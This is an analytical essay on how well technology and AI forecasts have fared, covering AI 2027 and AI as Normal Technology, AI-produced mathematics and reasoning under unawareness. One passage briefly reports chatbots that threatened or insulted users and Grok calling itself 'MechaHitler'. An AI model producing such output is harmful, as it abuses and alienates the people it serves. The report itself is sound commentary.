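Forecasters often mark their own work. In 2010 Ray Kurzweil graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 86 per cent entirely or essentially correct. The researcher Stuart Armstrong had volunteers grade Kurzweil's predictions for the same year, and they judged fewer than half true. Self-grading can also be harsh or careless. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) gives "probably D" to a prediction that a post written by AI would become popular on the website LessWrong in 2022, but says the search for such a post was not very thorough.

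### Pocket phones and artificial moons

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel judge the list and published the results in 2002. The panel thought that fewer than half of the forecasts had been both right and on time. It judged about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications correct, but less than 50 per cent of those in other fields. Since Kahn and Wiener had called all 100 innovations very likely, they were overconfident about most of the fields they covered.

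The successful forecasts included home computers that could communicate with the outside world, and pagers that might develop into two-way pocket phones. The failures included artificial moons that would light large areas at night, and flying platforms for individuals. Albright attributes the difference to steady trends in computing and communications, where components kept getting cheaper and better, while flying platforms had no similar trend.

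Most entries on the list describe a device, sometimes with an obvious use. "Pocket phones" would count as correct whether people carried them for emergencies or looked at them for five hours a day. Albright's 80 per cent is therefore good evidence that people can foresee devices when a trend is already under way, but it does not show that they can foresee how those devices will affect society.

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool studied forecasts about a single technology, the telephone, in more depth. For *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), he and his students collected forecasts made between the telephone's invention in 1876 and the Second World War and compared them with what happened.

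Alexander Graham Bell, the telephone's inventor, forecast its uses well. In March 1878 he wrote to investors describing wires that would run from houses, shops and factories to a central office, which could connect any two of them. He also expected the central offices in different cities to be joined. The first commercial exchange had opened two months earlier with 21 subscribers, so Bell, like Sarnoff, may have generalised from something he could already see. A year later William Preece, a senior engineer at the British Post Office who understood the device as well as almost anyone in Britain, told a parliamentary committee that Britain had less need of telephones than America because it had plenty of messenger boys.

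Pool found that the best forecasters had considered what was technically possible together with what customers would pay for. Some of them also ran telephone companies, so they were in a position to make their forecasts come true. The social consequences were harder to foresee, and forecasts of them are still hard to judge. A forecaster who predicted denser cities and one who predicted more scattered ones could both claim to have been right. The telephone helped companies fill skyscrapers, because offices no longer needed a stream of messengers in the lifts, but it also helped people and businesses move to the suburbs.

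### Two verdicts on futurists

In 2022 two graders reached nearly opposite conclusions about how well futurists do. Arb Research, a consultancy, collected predictions by three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. It scored each prediction 0 if it was clearly wrong, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if it was clearly right. It also rated difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something prescient with no trend to go on. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), which borrows the scale, reports that Asimov averaged 0.82 out of 2 for correctness on predictions that looked an average of 36 years ahead. Holden Karnofsky, the philanthropist who had asked for the study, thought Asimov's record impressive and Heinlein's poor, and concluded that the record of futurists seemed "fine".

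The programmer Dan Luu assessed the predictions of well-known futurists such as Kurzweil and the physicist Michio Kaku. Most of the futurists he could score were right about 10 per cent of the time or less. People with detailed knowledge of one industry did much better. Luu's examples included Microsoft executives, whose internal memos about the software business became public during legal cases.

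Arb and Luu disagree partly because they graded different people, but they also applied different standards. Suppose a futurist makes ten predictions, of which two are clearly right, four are near misses and four are wrong. A grader who counts only clear successes gives a score of 20 per cent, while one who gives half marks for near misses gives 40 per cent. Luu also looked at Arb's grading and thought it too generous.

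Neither score separates the levels of description, but one of Asimov's best-known pieces shows that a forecaster can do well at one level and badly at another. In a 1964 newspaper essay about the world of 2014, he predicted that people would see as well as hear each other on the telephone and read documents on the same screen. He also predicted that robots would exist but would be neither common nor very good. He was right about the devices and roughly right about their uses. His most interesting forecasts were wrong. He reasoned that machines would do nearly all routine work, that boredom would become a serious and widespread disease, and that psychiatry would be the most important medical specialty. Luu's more successful forecasters mostly described uses, in the form of products and markets a few years ahead. None of the four studies tested forecasts of the categories people would come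 to use, and few of the forecasters had offered any.

### A 2021 forecast of 2026

In August 2021, fifteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how AI might develop from 2022 to 2026. An outside grader identified 35 predictions for the first three years and judged 19 completely correct, 9 ambiguous or partly correct, and 7 completely wrong. The share that was completely correct fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024.

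That is a strong record for a story that Kokotajlo offered as only one way events might go. But the grader spent only about an hour on the scoring, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who was working with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027* around that time. The grader reports an average correctness of 1.43 out of 2, but the marks for each year work out to about 1.34. Both figures are well above Asimov's 0.82, but the comparison means little because Asimov was looking decades ahead.

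The most impressive predictions were about money and computing power. Kokotajlo expected the largest training run by 2024 to use about 5 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a reader of the grading pointed to a model trained that year with roughly 3 × 10^25. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that he also predicted models that reason step by step in writing and sweeping US export controls on AI chips.

Kokotajlo's worst misses included a forecast that enthusiasm for AI would fade in 2024 when expectations were not met. He also expected a chip shortage to ease because the industry would have built many new factories. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists further errors. He predicted that the US would restrict chip exports in mid-2024 and that AI would first beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. In both cases he was right about the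 kind of event and wrong about the date. His error about AI-written propaganda was different, because the rise he predicted had not happened by the time *AI 2027* came out.

The grader had the impression that specific technical claims were generally more accurate than claims about society. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, share this view, although they disagree with Kokotajlo about nearly everything beyond the next few years. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that his predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate", while those about social impacts were mostly wrong even in direction. They report that Kokotajlo conceded this in a podcast discussion with one of them.

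Some of the social forecasts were also vague enough that a less candid forecaster could have claimed them as successes. Kokotajlo had expected the internet to split into ideological territories, including one for Mormons. In the discussion of the grading, he agreed that this "totally didn't happen", but then joked that Musk had bought Twitter and Donald Trump had created Truth Social, so things might be on track after all. He also noted, as a counterexample, that many left-wing people still used Twitter.

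The forecast became well known because so much of it came true, so it cannot show how well AI forecasters do in general. A fair test would use a sample of forecasts chosen in 2021. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a long 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, was famous before anyone could check it. In *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outsider judged three of its major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly released models would fade away. It concerned who would have the technology, and the essay's argument about relations between countries partly depended on it. The grader wrote down in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which leaves less room for hindsight.

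### Is *AI 2027* happening more slowly?

*AI 2027* is easier to grade because its writers tried to be as concrete as possible. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's account of 2025 with what had happened and concluded that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. They published their figures in a spreadsheet, so anyone can check the arithmetic, but they were grading their own scenario and decided what to count and whether each description fitted.

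For each quantity, they estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier. A value of 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the story, and 0.5 means half as fast. As a rough example, the story, published in April 2025, has the leading AI company reach a value of $500 billion in June. OpenAI was worth that much in October, about six months after publication rather than two, which gives a multiplier of about a third.

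OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real faults in software, the story had the best score rising from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5 per cent.

If everything continued at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the events of one year in the story would take about eighteen and a half months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) used this pace in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* to project that AI would automate coding in 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo later added that data available by July suggested a pace of about 75 per cent. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent.

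These figures depend on how the predictions are averaged, which is hard to settle. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. If every prediction counts equally, the average is 75 per cent and the median 84. Lifland and Kokotajlo did not want computing power to dominate, so they preferred to average within each category first, a reasonable choice that lowered their own forecast's score to between 58 and 66 per cent.

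Correcting an error in the group's published graph of how long a coding task AI could complete also changed one measure of progress. Progress was about a third slower than the line on the published graph (0.66 times as fast) but slightly faster than a line the group's model would actually have produced (1.04 times as fast).

A more basic limitation is that the multiplier measures how fast events are following the predicted course, so it cannot show whether they have taken a different one. Lifland and Kokotajlo recognise this, and in their method a grader first checks whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely". That check depends on the qualitative predictions, which have no multiplier.

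### Three passages from the story

In the story's account of mid-2025, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but few people use them. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded this as correct. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, its announcement showed the system booking a trip, and the product struggled to attract users. The prediction covers both the product and how people responded to it, and could easily have turned out false. But the story also mentions Operator, an earlier agent that had already failed to become popular, so the forecast extended a pattern its writers had just seen.

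Another passage describes coding agents that take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack and make substantial changes on their own. Lifland and Kokotajlo called this fairly accurate. People did let coding agents work more independently, and one such product, Claude Code, was earning more than $500 million a year by September. They didn't find that people used the agents especially heavily through chat programs, but thought the "spirit" of the prediction was right. Most readers would probably agree, but a grader who judges a forecast by its spirit can excuse almost any wrong detail.

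The third passage puts OpenBrain, the fictional company, three to nine months ahead of its rivals. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that the real gap between the top American companies was zero to two months. The forecast was clearly wrong here, and the error matters because one company's lead shapes how the government and China respond in the rest of the story. One reader objected that even this correction was too generous to the forecast, since different companies were ahead in different areas and it no longer made sense to call any of them the leader. If so, the writers misjudged the structure of the race as well as the size of the lead.

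Other passages could hardly have turned out wrong. The story describes companies training models to follow a written specification of good behaviour, which Lifland and Kokotajlo noted was already happening when they published it. They also had trouble judging a prediction that there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots had threatened or insulted users without prompting. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". They did not decide whether the prediction had failed, because a footnote in the scenario excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoked and this case was only partly provoked.

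Nearly all of these passages describe devices and their uses, at most nine months ahead. The story's larger claims about jobs, protests and Chinese policy are mostly set in 2026 and 2027, and the February grading did not cover them. The grading is a good result for short-range description by people who follow the technology closely, and Pool and Luu would probably have expected it.

### Five months ahead

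In November 2026, the same group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that one important part of the *AI 2027* scenario, AI speeding up AI progress, was running five months early. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The update takes this to mean that AI itself has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7.

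Attributing 80 per cent of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale gives about the same factor, since 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3. With the same 80 per cent share, AI's contribution could range from about 1.2 to 2.4, so the five-month lead is much less certain than it sounds.

The announcement is still striking because the group had not expected it. Its February grading had found that AI's contribution to software research was behind schedule. Less than three months before the announcement, even the most aggressive version of its newer forecasting model gave a speed-up this large by November a probability of under 4 per cent. The older story was closer to METR's estimate than the newer model was, partly because it deliberately depicted fast progress and so would look accurate whenever something happened early.

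This measure is also more relevant to the character of the change than a company's stock market value, because the story's central event is an intelligence explosion. METR's estimate suggests that the first step towards one has begun, but it does not show that each gain will lead to a larger one. A single large gain in productivity, followed by years of ordinary progress, could look the same in November 2026.

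### AI as normal technology

Twelve days after *AI 2027* appeared, Narayanan and Kapoor published a rival description, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They described AI as a tool that people can control and that will change society through the same slow process as earlier inventions. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes their most testable claim, that large economic and social effects will take decades.

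Their reason is that many steps separate a new capability from its effects. Suppose an AI system learns to read scans as well as a radiologist. Hospitals still have to test it, insurers have to agree to pay for it, someone has to accept liability for mistakes, and radiologists have to reorganise their work around it. Each step takes time, and most would still be necessary if the system were more intelligent. These steps also give people many chances to influence the result.

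Narayanan and Kapoor think technical capabilities are more predictable than social effects, which emerge from complicated interactions between technology and people. They point out that AI companions and the mental health problems some people called "AI psychosis" surprised most observers, whereas the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not happened by September 2025. These examples fit the older evidence from Kahn, Wiener and Asimov. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar limit in their own forecast. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

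Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis that AI is a normal technology is difficult to grade. The journalist Derek Thompson, summarising it, lists things that are normal for a new technology, including financial bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs, an early period of chaotic safety failures, and arms races between attackers and defenders. If all of these are normal, none of them can count against the thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that many readers find it almost tautological, and say its core is the causal account, not any specific impact. It is therefore closer to one of Popper's conditional forecasts than to a story like *AI 2027*, and harder to prove wrong.

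Narayanan and Kapoor do, however, accept that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if "strong AGI" is developed and deployed within a decade. They say this in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 essay written jointly by people from both camps. The essay defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, at virtually everything. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that for at least 50 years there will be many jobs that people do better than the best AI.

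A year later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announced a new research organisation. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI takes effect. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials take years. They want researchers to ask how trials could be made quicker instead of treating the delay as the end of the argument.

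Narayanan and Kapoor now give more emphasis to recursive self-improvement, AI's ability to improve AI. They had earlier explained that they said little about it because they doubted it would lead to superintelligence. In the restatement, the first item on the research agenda is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They have not adopted their opponents' view, but they now treat the question as one that evidence could settle.

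### Which observations would separate the two views?

Much of the evidence people cite for one side is equally consistent with the other. In the joint essay, both sides agree that AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that it may still fail to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. A record test score or an embarrassing mistake is therefore weak evidence for either side.

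The disagreement is about what happens once AI can do most of a kind of work. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the writers of *AI 2027* say they expect a loop of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems that overcome the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Some observations would favour one view over the other:

| Situation | Expected if AI is a normal technology | Expected if *AI 2027* is broadly right |
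|---|---|---|
| AI does nearly all the tasks in AI research | Progress waits for experiments, data and feedback from real use | Progress speeds up many times over, with little outside feedback |
| AI takes over part of a job | Workers move to the tasks that remain | AI soon does those tasks as well |
| AI becomes better than people at a whole occupation | Organisations take decades to change | Organisations change within a few years, or new ones replace them |
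| AI attempts long research projects with no clear right answer | Its work stays well below that of experts for years | Its work catches up soon after it masters tasks that are easy to check |

There is some evidence on the first and last of these. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic favours *AI 2027*, although a doubling is far less than the explosive growth the story describes. On the other side, Kapoor and colleagues had frontier AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers, and expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" them. They see a widening gap between tasks whose results anyone can verify and tasks where success is a matter of judgement. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, and if reviewers start accepting the papers within a year or two, this part of their case will be much weaker.

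A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* offers a simpler test, reporting that Narayanan would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. The report is second-hand, and as usual, someone must decide how general is general enough. But a dated test like this is more useful than another argument about whether "normal" is the right word.

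In their joint essay, the two camps also expected that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and AI would not be able to discover new science independently. The second prediction is already in doubt, because on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an AI model on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing.

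Both camps were wrong by more than two years if mathematics counts as science and choosing the problem does not count as help. A defender of the forecast could say that people chose the problems, or that science means experiments. Nobody doubts that the model found new mathematics, but the essay does not define "independently" or "new science", so a grader could mark the forecast right or wrong.

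### Would AI mainly find counterexamples?

Mathematics also provides a test of an expectation about the kind of change. Once AI began to settle open problems, it was natural to expect mostly counterexamples. To disprove a claim about every whole number, you need only one number for which it fails. A computer can try many candidates, and anyone can check the one it finds. Proving that a claim holds for every number usually requires an argument, which seemed to suit people better.

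Early results appeared to fit. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math*, mathematicians announced within a week of each other in July 2026 that two conjectures were false, one 30 years old and the other, the Maxwell conjecture, 153 years old. Someone who extrapolated from that month would have expected AI to become very good at refuting people's conjectures while people went on proving the theorems.

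The expectation failed within months. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a LessWrong post from December, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and recorded which had been settled, by whom and how. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 had been settled in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results that people found over the past decade.

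Leech and colleagues had found nearly the same share in OpenAI's October release, where 78 of the 372 results (21 per cent) were counterexamples. The two counts probably overlap, because OpenAI's model solved some of the famous problems that djbinder ranked. They are still enough to reject the idea that AI mainly finds counterexamples, since that would require a share well above half.

They are less informative about whether AI is relatively better at one kind of task. The share of counterexamples depends on how many of the attempted conjectures were false. If four-fifths were true, even a perfect mathematician could refute only one in five. Comparing AI with people helps, but the two did not work on the same problems, and people had already solved many of the easier ones.

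The mistake resembles that of people who judged computers by ENIAC, taking the first version of a technology as a guide to what it would always be good for. But the forecast was a reasonable guess about the kind of change, it specified an outcome that would prove it wrong, and anyone could check it within half a year. Few of the social forecasts in *AI 2027* or *AI as Normal Technology* are as easy to check.

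Specialists misjudged something subtler, the order in which results would arrive. One of the October papers proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin region that narrows to nothing. The paper's main contribution was to make two existing methods work together. In a comment that Leech and colleagues quote, the number theorist Frank Calegari observed that mathematicians had never expected anyone to get this far without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. A proof of the full hypothesis followed about six weeks later.

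## How can a forecast allow for possibilities nobody has described?

The number theorists surprised by OpenAI's October paper had considered a result of that kind, but thought it unlikely to come without a full proof. Never having thought of a possibility is different, and economists and philosophers call it unawareness. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) quotes a description of it as a "lack of conception rather than the lack of information". People who think a flood unlikely can still buy insurance or watch the river, which they would not do if they had never thought of floods.

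In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) give the example of Columbus, who presumably considered sinking, turning back and reaching India, but not finding an unknown continent. They distinguish this from failing to see a connection between familiar things. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants off the patients, and the bowls bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. The doctors knew about standing water and yellow fever, but did not see that one could lead to the other.

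Ordinary probability theory starts from a complete list of outcomes whose probabilities add up to 1. A forecaster who gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has nothing left for a third. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from new evidence, can't add outcomes to the list, because it only removes those the evidence excludes and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

A single discovery can add many entries to the list of possibilities. Suppose a hospital is considering two AI systems, and its managers think each will either help patients or make no difference. There are 2² = 4 combinations. If someone points out that a system could also harm patients, there are 3² = 9. If someone instead finds a third system to consider, there are 2³ = 8. The third system only splits each old combination in two, so the managers can divide up the probabilities they already have. The possibility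 of harm adds five combinations that the old list did not cover, so the managers have to take probability from the original four and assign it to the new ones.

### The uses of a screwdriver

The biologist Stuart Kauffman thinks that nobody could complete such a list even in principle. His example is a screwdriver, which can turn screws, open paint tins, wedge a door or stab someone. He argued with Giuseppe Longo and Maël Montévil in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012) that the uses of things are indefinite in number and have no natural order. You can get from any whole number to the next by adding 1, but there is no similar step from "opens paint tins" to the next use of a screwdriver. Kauffman concludes that no procedure could list all the uses, or reliably find new ones.

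Kauffman applies this mainly to evolution. Part of a cell may happen to do something useful in a new environment, and natural selection then preserves it. The new use changes what can evolve next, so biologists cannot list all the possibilities at the start, the way a physicist can list the possible positions and speeds of the planets. He extended the argument to the economy in *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013). *Economic Opportunity and Evolution* similarly argues that economic activity keeps creating possibilities that "cannot be meaningfully listed". For example, engineers designed graphics chips to draw video games, and researchers later found that the chips were very good for training neural networks. In Kauffman's terms, the chips enabled modern AI but did not cause it.

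A computer could print every possible string of letters and spaces in order of length, and every use that anyone could ever describe in English would eventually appear, so the claim about listing is too strong if taken literally. But there are about 10^143 strings of just 100 characters, and almost all of them are gibberish. The computer would also print "trains neural networks" alongside thousands of uses that don't work, without marking which ones do. A forecaster would still have to recognise the uses that matter, which is almost as bad as being unable to list them.

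Bugbee, in *The Consequences of Metaphysics*, also concludes that Kauffman's arguments fail, after comparing them with the philosopher Charles Peirce's work on continuity. *Stuart Kauffman's Metaphysics of the Adjacent Possible* criticises a larger theory of Kauffman's, in which living things form a domain that physics cannot explain. Forecasters don't need to settle that dispute, because they rarely need a complete list of possible uses. A prison governor can ban screwdrivers from cells without thinking of every way to hurt someone with one. The governor only needs to have the category "weapon" and to know that a screwdriver is hard, pointed and easy to hide. A broad category can cover many uses that nobody has described, as long as someone has thought of the category.

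### Adding "something else" to the list

A forecaster can add "something else" to the list of possibilities and give it some probability. The philosopher Abner Shimony called this the catch-all hypothesis in 1970. It makes the list complete, but Salmon (1990) explains in *The Appraisal of Theories* why it is hard to use.

Suppose the number of office clerks is falling, and an economist has two explanations. She gives a probability of 0.5 to AI doing the clerks' work, 0.3 to a recession, and 0.2 to something else. She then learns that company profits are rising. She thinks this had an 80 per cent chance of happening if AI is the cause and a 20 per cent chance if a recession is. By Bayes's theorem, the new probability that AI is the cause is

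(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × *x*)

where *x* is the chance of rising profits if the cause is something else. If *x* is 0, the answer is 87 per cent, and if *x* is 1, it is 61 per cent. The economist has no good way to choose *x*, because "something else" covers every explanation that nobody has thought of, and each would make rising profits likely or unlikely to a different degree. Salmon says that working it out would require predicting the future of science, which is close to what Karl Popper thought impossible.

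Salmon compares only the explanations people have stated. AI is then between six and seven times as likely as a recession, whatever *x* is, because the unknown term cancels out of the ratio. This ratio is enough to choose between two theories, but not to decide whether to rely on either. In the nineteenth century, physicists had good reason to prefer the wave theory of light to the particle theory, but neither could explain why some gases absorb light of one precise colour and let through light of almost the same colour. Salmon observes that, in hindsight, the catch-all was looking very strong.

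Forgetting the catch-all can also make weak evidence look conclusive. In 1610 Galileo saw that Venus has a full set of phases, like the Moon. Copernicus's system, in which the planets go round the Sun, guarantees these phases, while Ptolemy's, with the Earth at the centre, makes them impossible. Anyone who knew only those two systems would have concluded that Copernicus was right. But Tycho Brahe had proposed a third, in which the Sun goes round the Earth and the other planets go round the Sun, and it predicts the same phases.

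A forecast needs a catch-all even when the answer is a number. A discussion reproduced in Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2015) uses the example of the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. A chemist could spread probability over every temperature and still be wrong, because californium might turn straight into gas or soften gradually like glass. Forecasts of the year AGI will arrive have the same weakness. They can cover every year from now on, and "never", and still leave out the possibility that AI develops so unevenly that no single year is the right answer.

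de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the catch-all. Her example is someone who receives a wrapped book and has thought of only two kinds, novels and poetry. If the giver loves experimental literature, "something else" may be the best guess, even though the recipient can't say what else there is. Shimony similarly recommended giving the catch-all a fairly high probability in science, because the correct theory has often been one that nobody had yet thought of. De Canson is right that people can know something about a possibility they can't describe. It is easier, though, to know how much probability the catch-all deserves at the start than how much to change it when profits rise.

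Forecasters can sometimes use past surprises to get a starting figure for the chance of something nobody has described. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, observe that people seem to learn which situations are likely to contain things they haven't thought of. In 1953 I.J. Good published a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. You divide the number of kinds you have seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a regulator has recorded 200 accidents involving AI, and 12 kinds of accident have happened only once, the chance that the next accident will be of a new kind is about 12/200, or 6 per cent. The calculation doesn't identify what the new kind will be. It also assumes that future accidents will come from the same mix as past ones, so it is least reliable just after a company releases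 a very different system.

### Making room for a new possibility

Once someone has thought of the missing possibility, the forecaster has to revise the old probabilities. Karni and Vierø propose a rule called reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the ratios between those probabilities the same.

Suppose that in 1910 an investor thought wireless would mainly serve ships, with a probability of 0.6, or mainly reach places without telephone wires, with a probability of 0.4. The investor then thinks of broadcasting and gives it 0.25. That leaves 0.75 for the other two, so the investor multiplies each by 0.75:

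- ships: 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45
- places without wires: 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30
- broadcasting: 0.25

An investor who gave radio a 0.6 probability of being used mainly by ships and a 0.4 probability of being used mainly in places without wires would still consider ships one and a half times as likely after adding broadcasting as a third possibility. This method is called reverse Bayesianism because it runs ordinary Bayesian learning backwards. If the investor later learned that broadcasting was impossible, ordinary Bayesian learning would remove it and restore the original 0.6 and 0.4.

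Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about how people choose. The most important is that discovering a new outcome should not change someone's preference between two bets that differ only in what they pay on the old outcomes. If the investor preferred a bet on ships to a bet on remote places, thinking of broadcasting gives them no reason to switch. Chakravarty and colleagues mention an experiment whose results were consistent with the rule, but the experiment is evidence of how people revise their beliefs, not of how they should.

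The rule doesn't determine whether the investor should give broadcasting a probability of 0.25 or 0.02. Karni and Vierø admit this and reply that ordinary Bayesians don't say where their starting probabilities come from either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it leaves out the number an investor would most want. The original rule also assumes that every old possibility remains possible after the discovery. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later presented a version in which a discovery can rule some of them out.

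### Discoveries that change the comparison

Steele and Stefánsson show in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that the rule can fail. In their example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You conclude that they are probably having an affair rather than just being good friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, a possibility you had not considered. You should now think an affair less likely relative to friendship, because good friends might well plan a party together, but the rule would keep the ratio between the two unchanged.

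A defender could say that you first made room for the party, keeping the old ratio, and then learned something about the affair. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happened in between for you to learn from. They suggest keeping the ratio the same only when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between the old ones.

*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani 2020) gives two cases that are harder to repair. In the first, you are staying in a flat with Bob, a tenant, and his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and give each of them a probability of 0.5 of being the singer. Then it occurs to you that there could be another tenant. It seems right to lower both probabilities equally to allow for this, which makes "a tenant is singing" more likely than before.

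In the other case, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You give heads a probability of 0.5 and the lion 0.5. Then you learn that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. Heads should stay at 0.5, and the lion and Stonehenge should share the other 0.5.

Both cases begin with two equally likely outcomes, and in each you discover another way for one of them to come about. Yet in the flat the new possibility takes probability from both outcomes, and with the coin from only one. No rule based only on the old probabilities can give both answers. Mahtani thinks the difference comes from attitudes people already have towards things they haven't consciously considered. A guest who has visited the flat for years would be astonished to meet another tenant, while a first-time visitor would hardly be surprised.

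Forecasters of AI can easily overlook a possibility and then have to decide how to revise their probabilities when they learn of it. Suppose a forecaster who has thought only of American companies gives a 50 per cent chance that a company will build the first AGI and a 50 per cent chance that a government will. A colleague then mentions Chinese companies. If the forecaster had reasoned that companies and governments are equally good at such projects, the American and Chinese companies should share the original 50 per cent. If the forecaster had counted the serious competitors on each side, the companies' total share should rise. The probabilities alone don't show which revision is right, so it helps to write down the reasons for them too.

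Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies to Mahtani that people should first work out how the discovery changes their list of possibilities, and only then assign probabilities. This may save a version of the rule, but it moves most of the difficulty to the first step. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks there is still no satisfactory account of how people should revise their probabilities in these cases. Mahtani also sets aside radically new concepts, the kind that MacIntyre thought nobody could predict. It is hard to see what attitude someone in 1850 could have had, even unconsciously, towards a computer virus.

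### Plans that do tolerably well in many futures

A planner can avoid some of these problems by not relying on probabilities. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (RAND, 2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, describes an approach called robust decision making. Scenario planners usually write a handful of stories. Lempert, Popper and Bankes instead used a computer model to calculate how each plan would turn out in a very large number of futures, and looked for plans that did tolerably well in most of them.

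They measured a plan's failure by its "regret", how much worse it does in a given future than the best plan for that future. Suppose a government is preparing for AI to replace office workers. The table gives the total cost of three plans in billions of dollars, including the harm to workers, with the regret in brackets.

| Plan | Few jobs lost | Jobs lost slowly | Jobs lost fast | Largest regret |
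|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 (0) | 40 (20) | 100 (40) | 40 |
| Retrain everyone now | 30 (30) | 20 (0) | 60 (0) | 30 |
| Start small and expand if office vacancies fall by a fifth | 5 (5) | 25 (5) | 70 (10) | 10 |

Starting small is never the best plan, but it always comes within $10 billion of the best. It works because the government can watch for a fall in vacancies and change course when it sees one. Lempert, Popper and Bankes applied the method to economic growth and pollution over the twenty-first century. One plan that performed well set an early target for cutting pollution and let governments relax the target if meeting it proved too expensive.

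A government that is 90 per cent sure few jobs will be lost, and divides the remaining 10 per cent evenly among the other outcomes, would expect to pay $7 billion if it did nothing and $9.25 billion if it started small. The extra $2.25 billion is the price of a robust policy, which insures the government against being wrong. Paying it is sensible if the government distrusts its 90 per cent estimate, but wasteful if the estimate is sound.

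Like the nine questions behind the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, the computer model leaves out any future that depends on something nobody put into it. Someone in 1910 could have modelled wireless using the number of ships, the price of transmitters and the cost of telephone wire. The model could have produced a million futures, none of which included families listening to concerts by wireless. Analysts can ask outsiders to suggest futures that would make a plan fail and then add the missing variables, but somebody still has to think of those futures.

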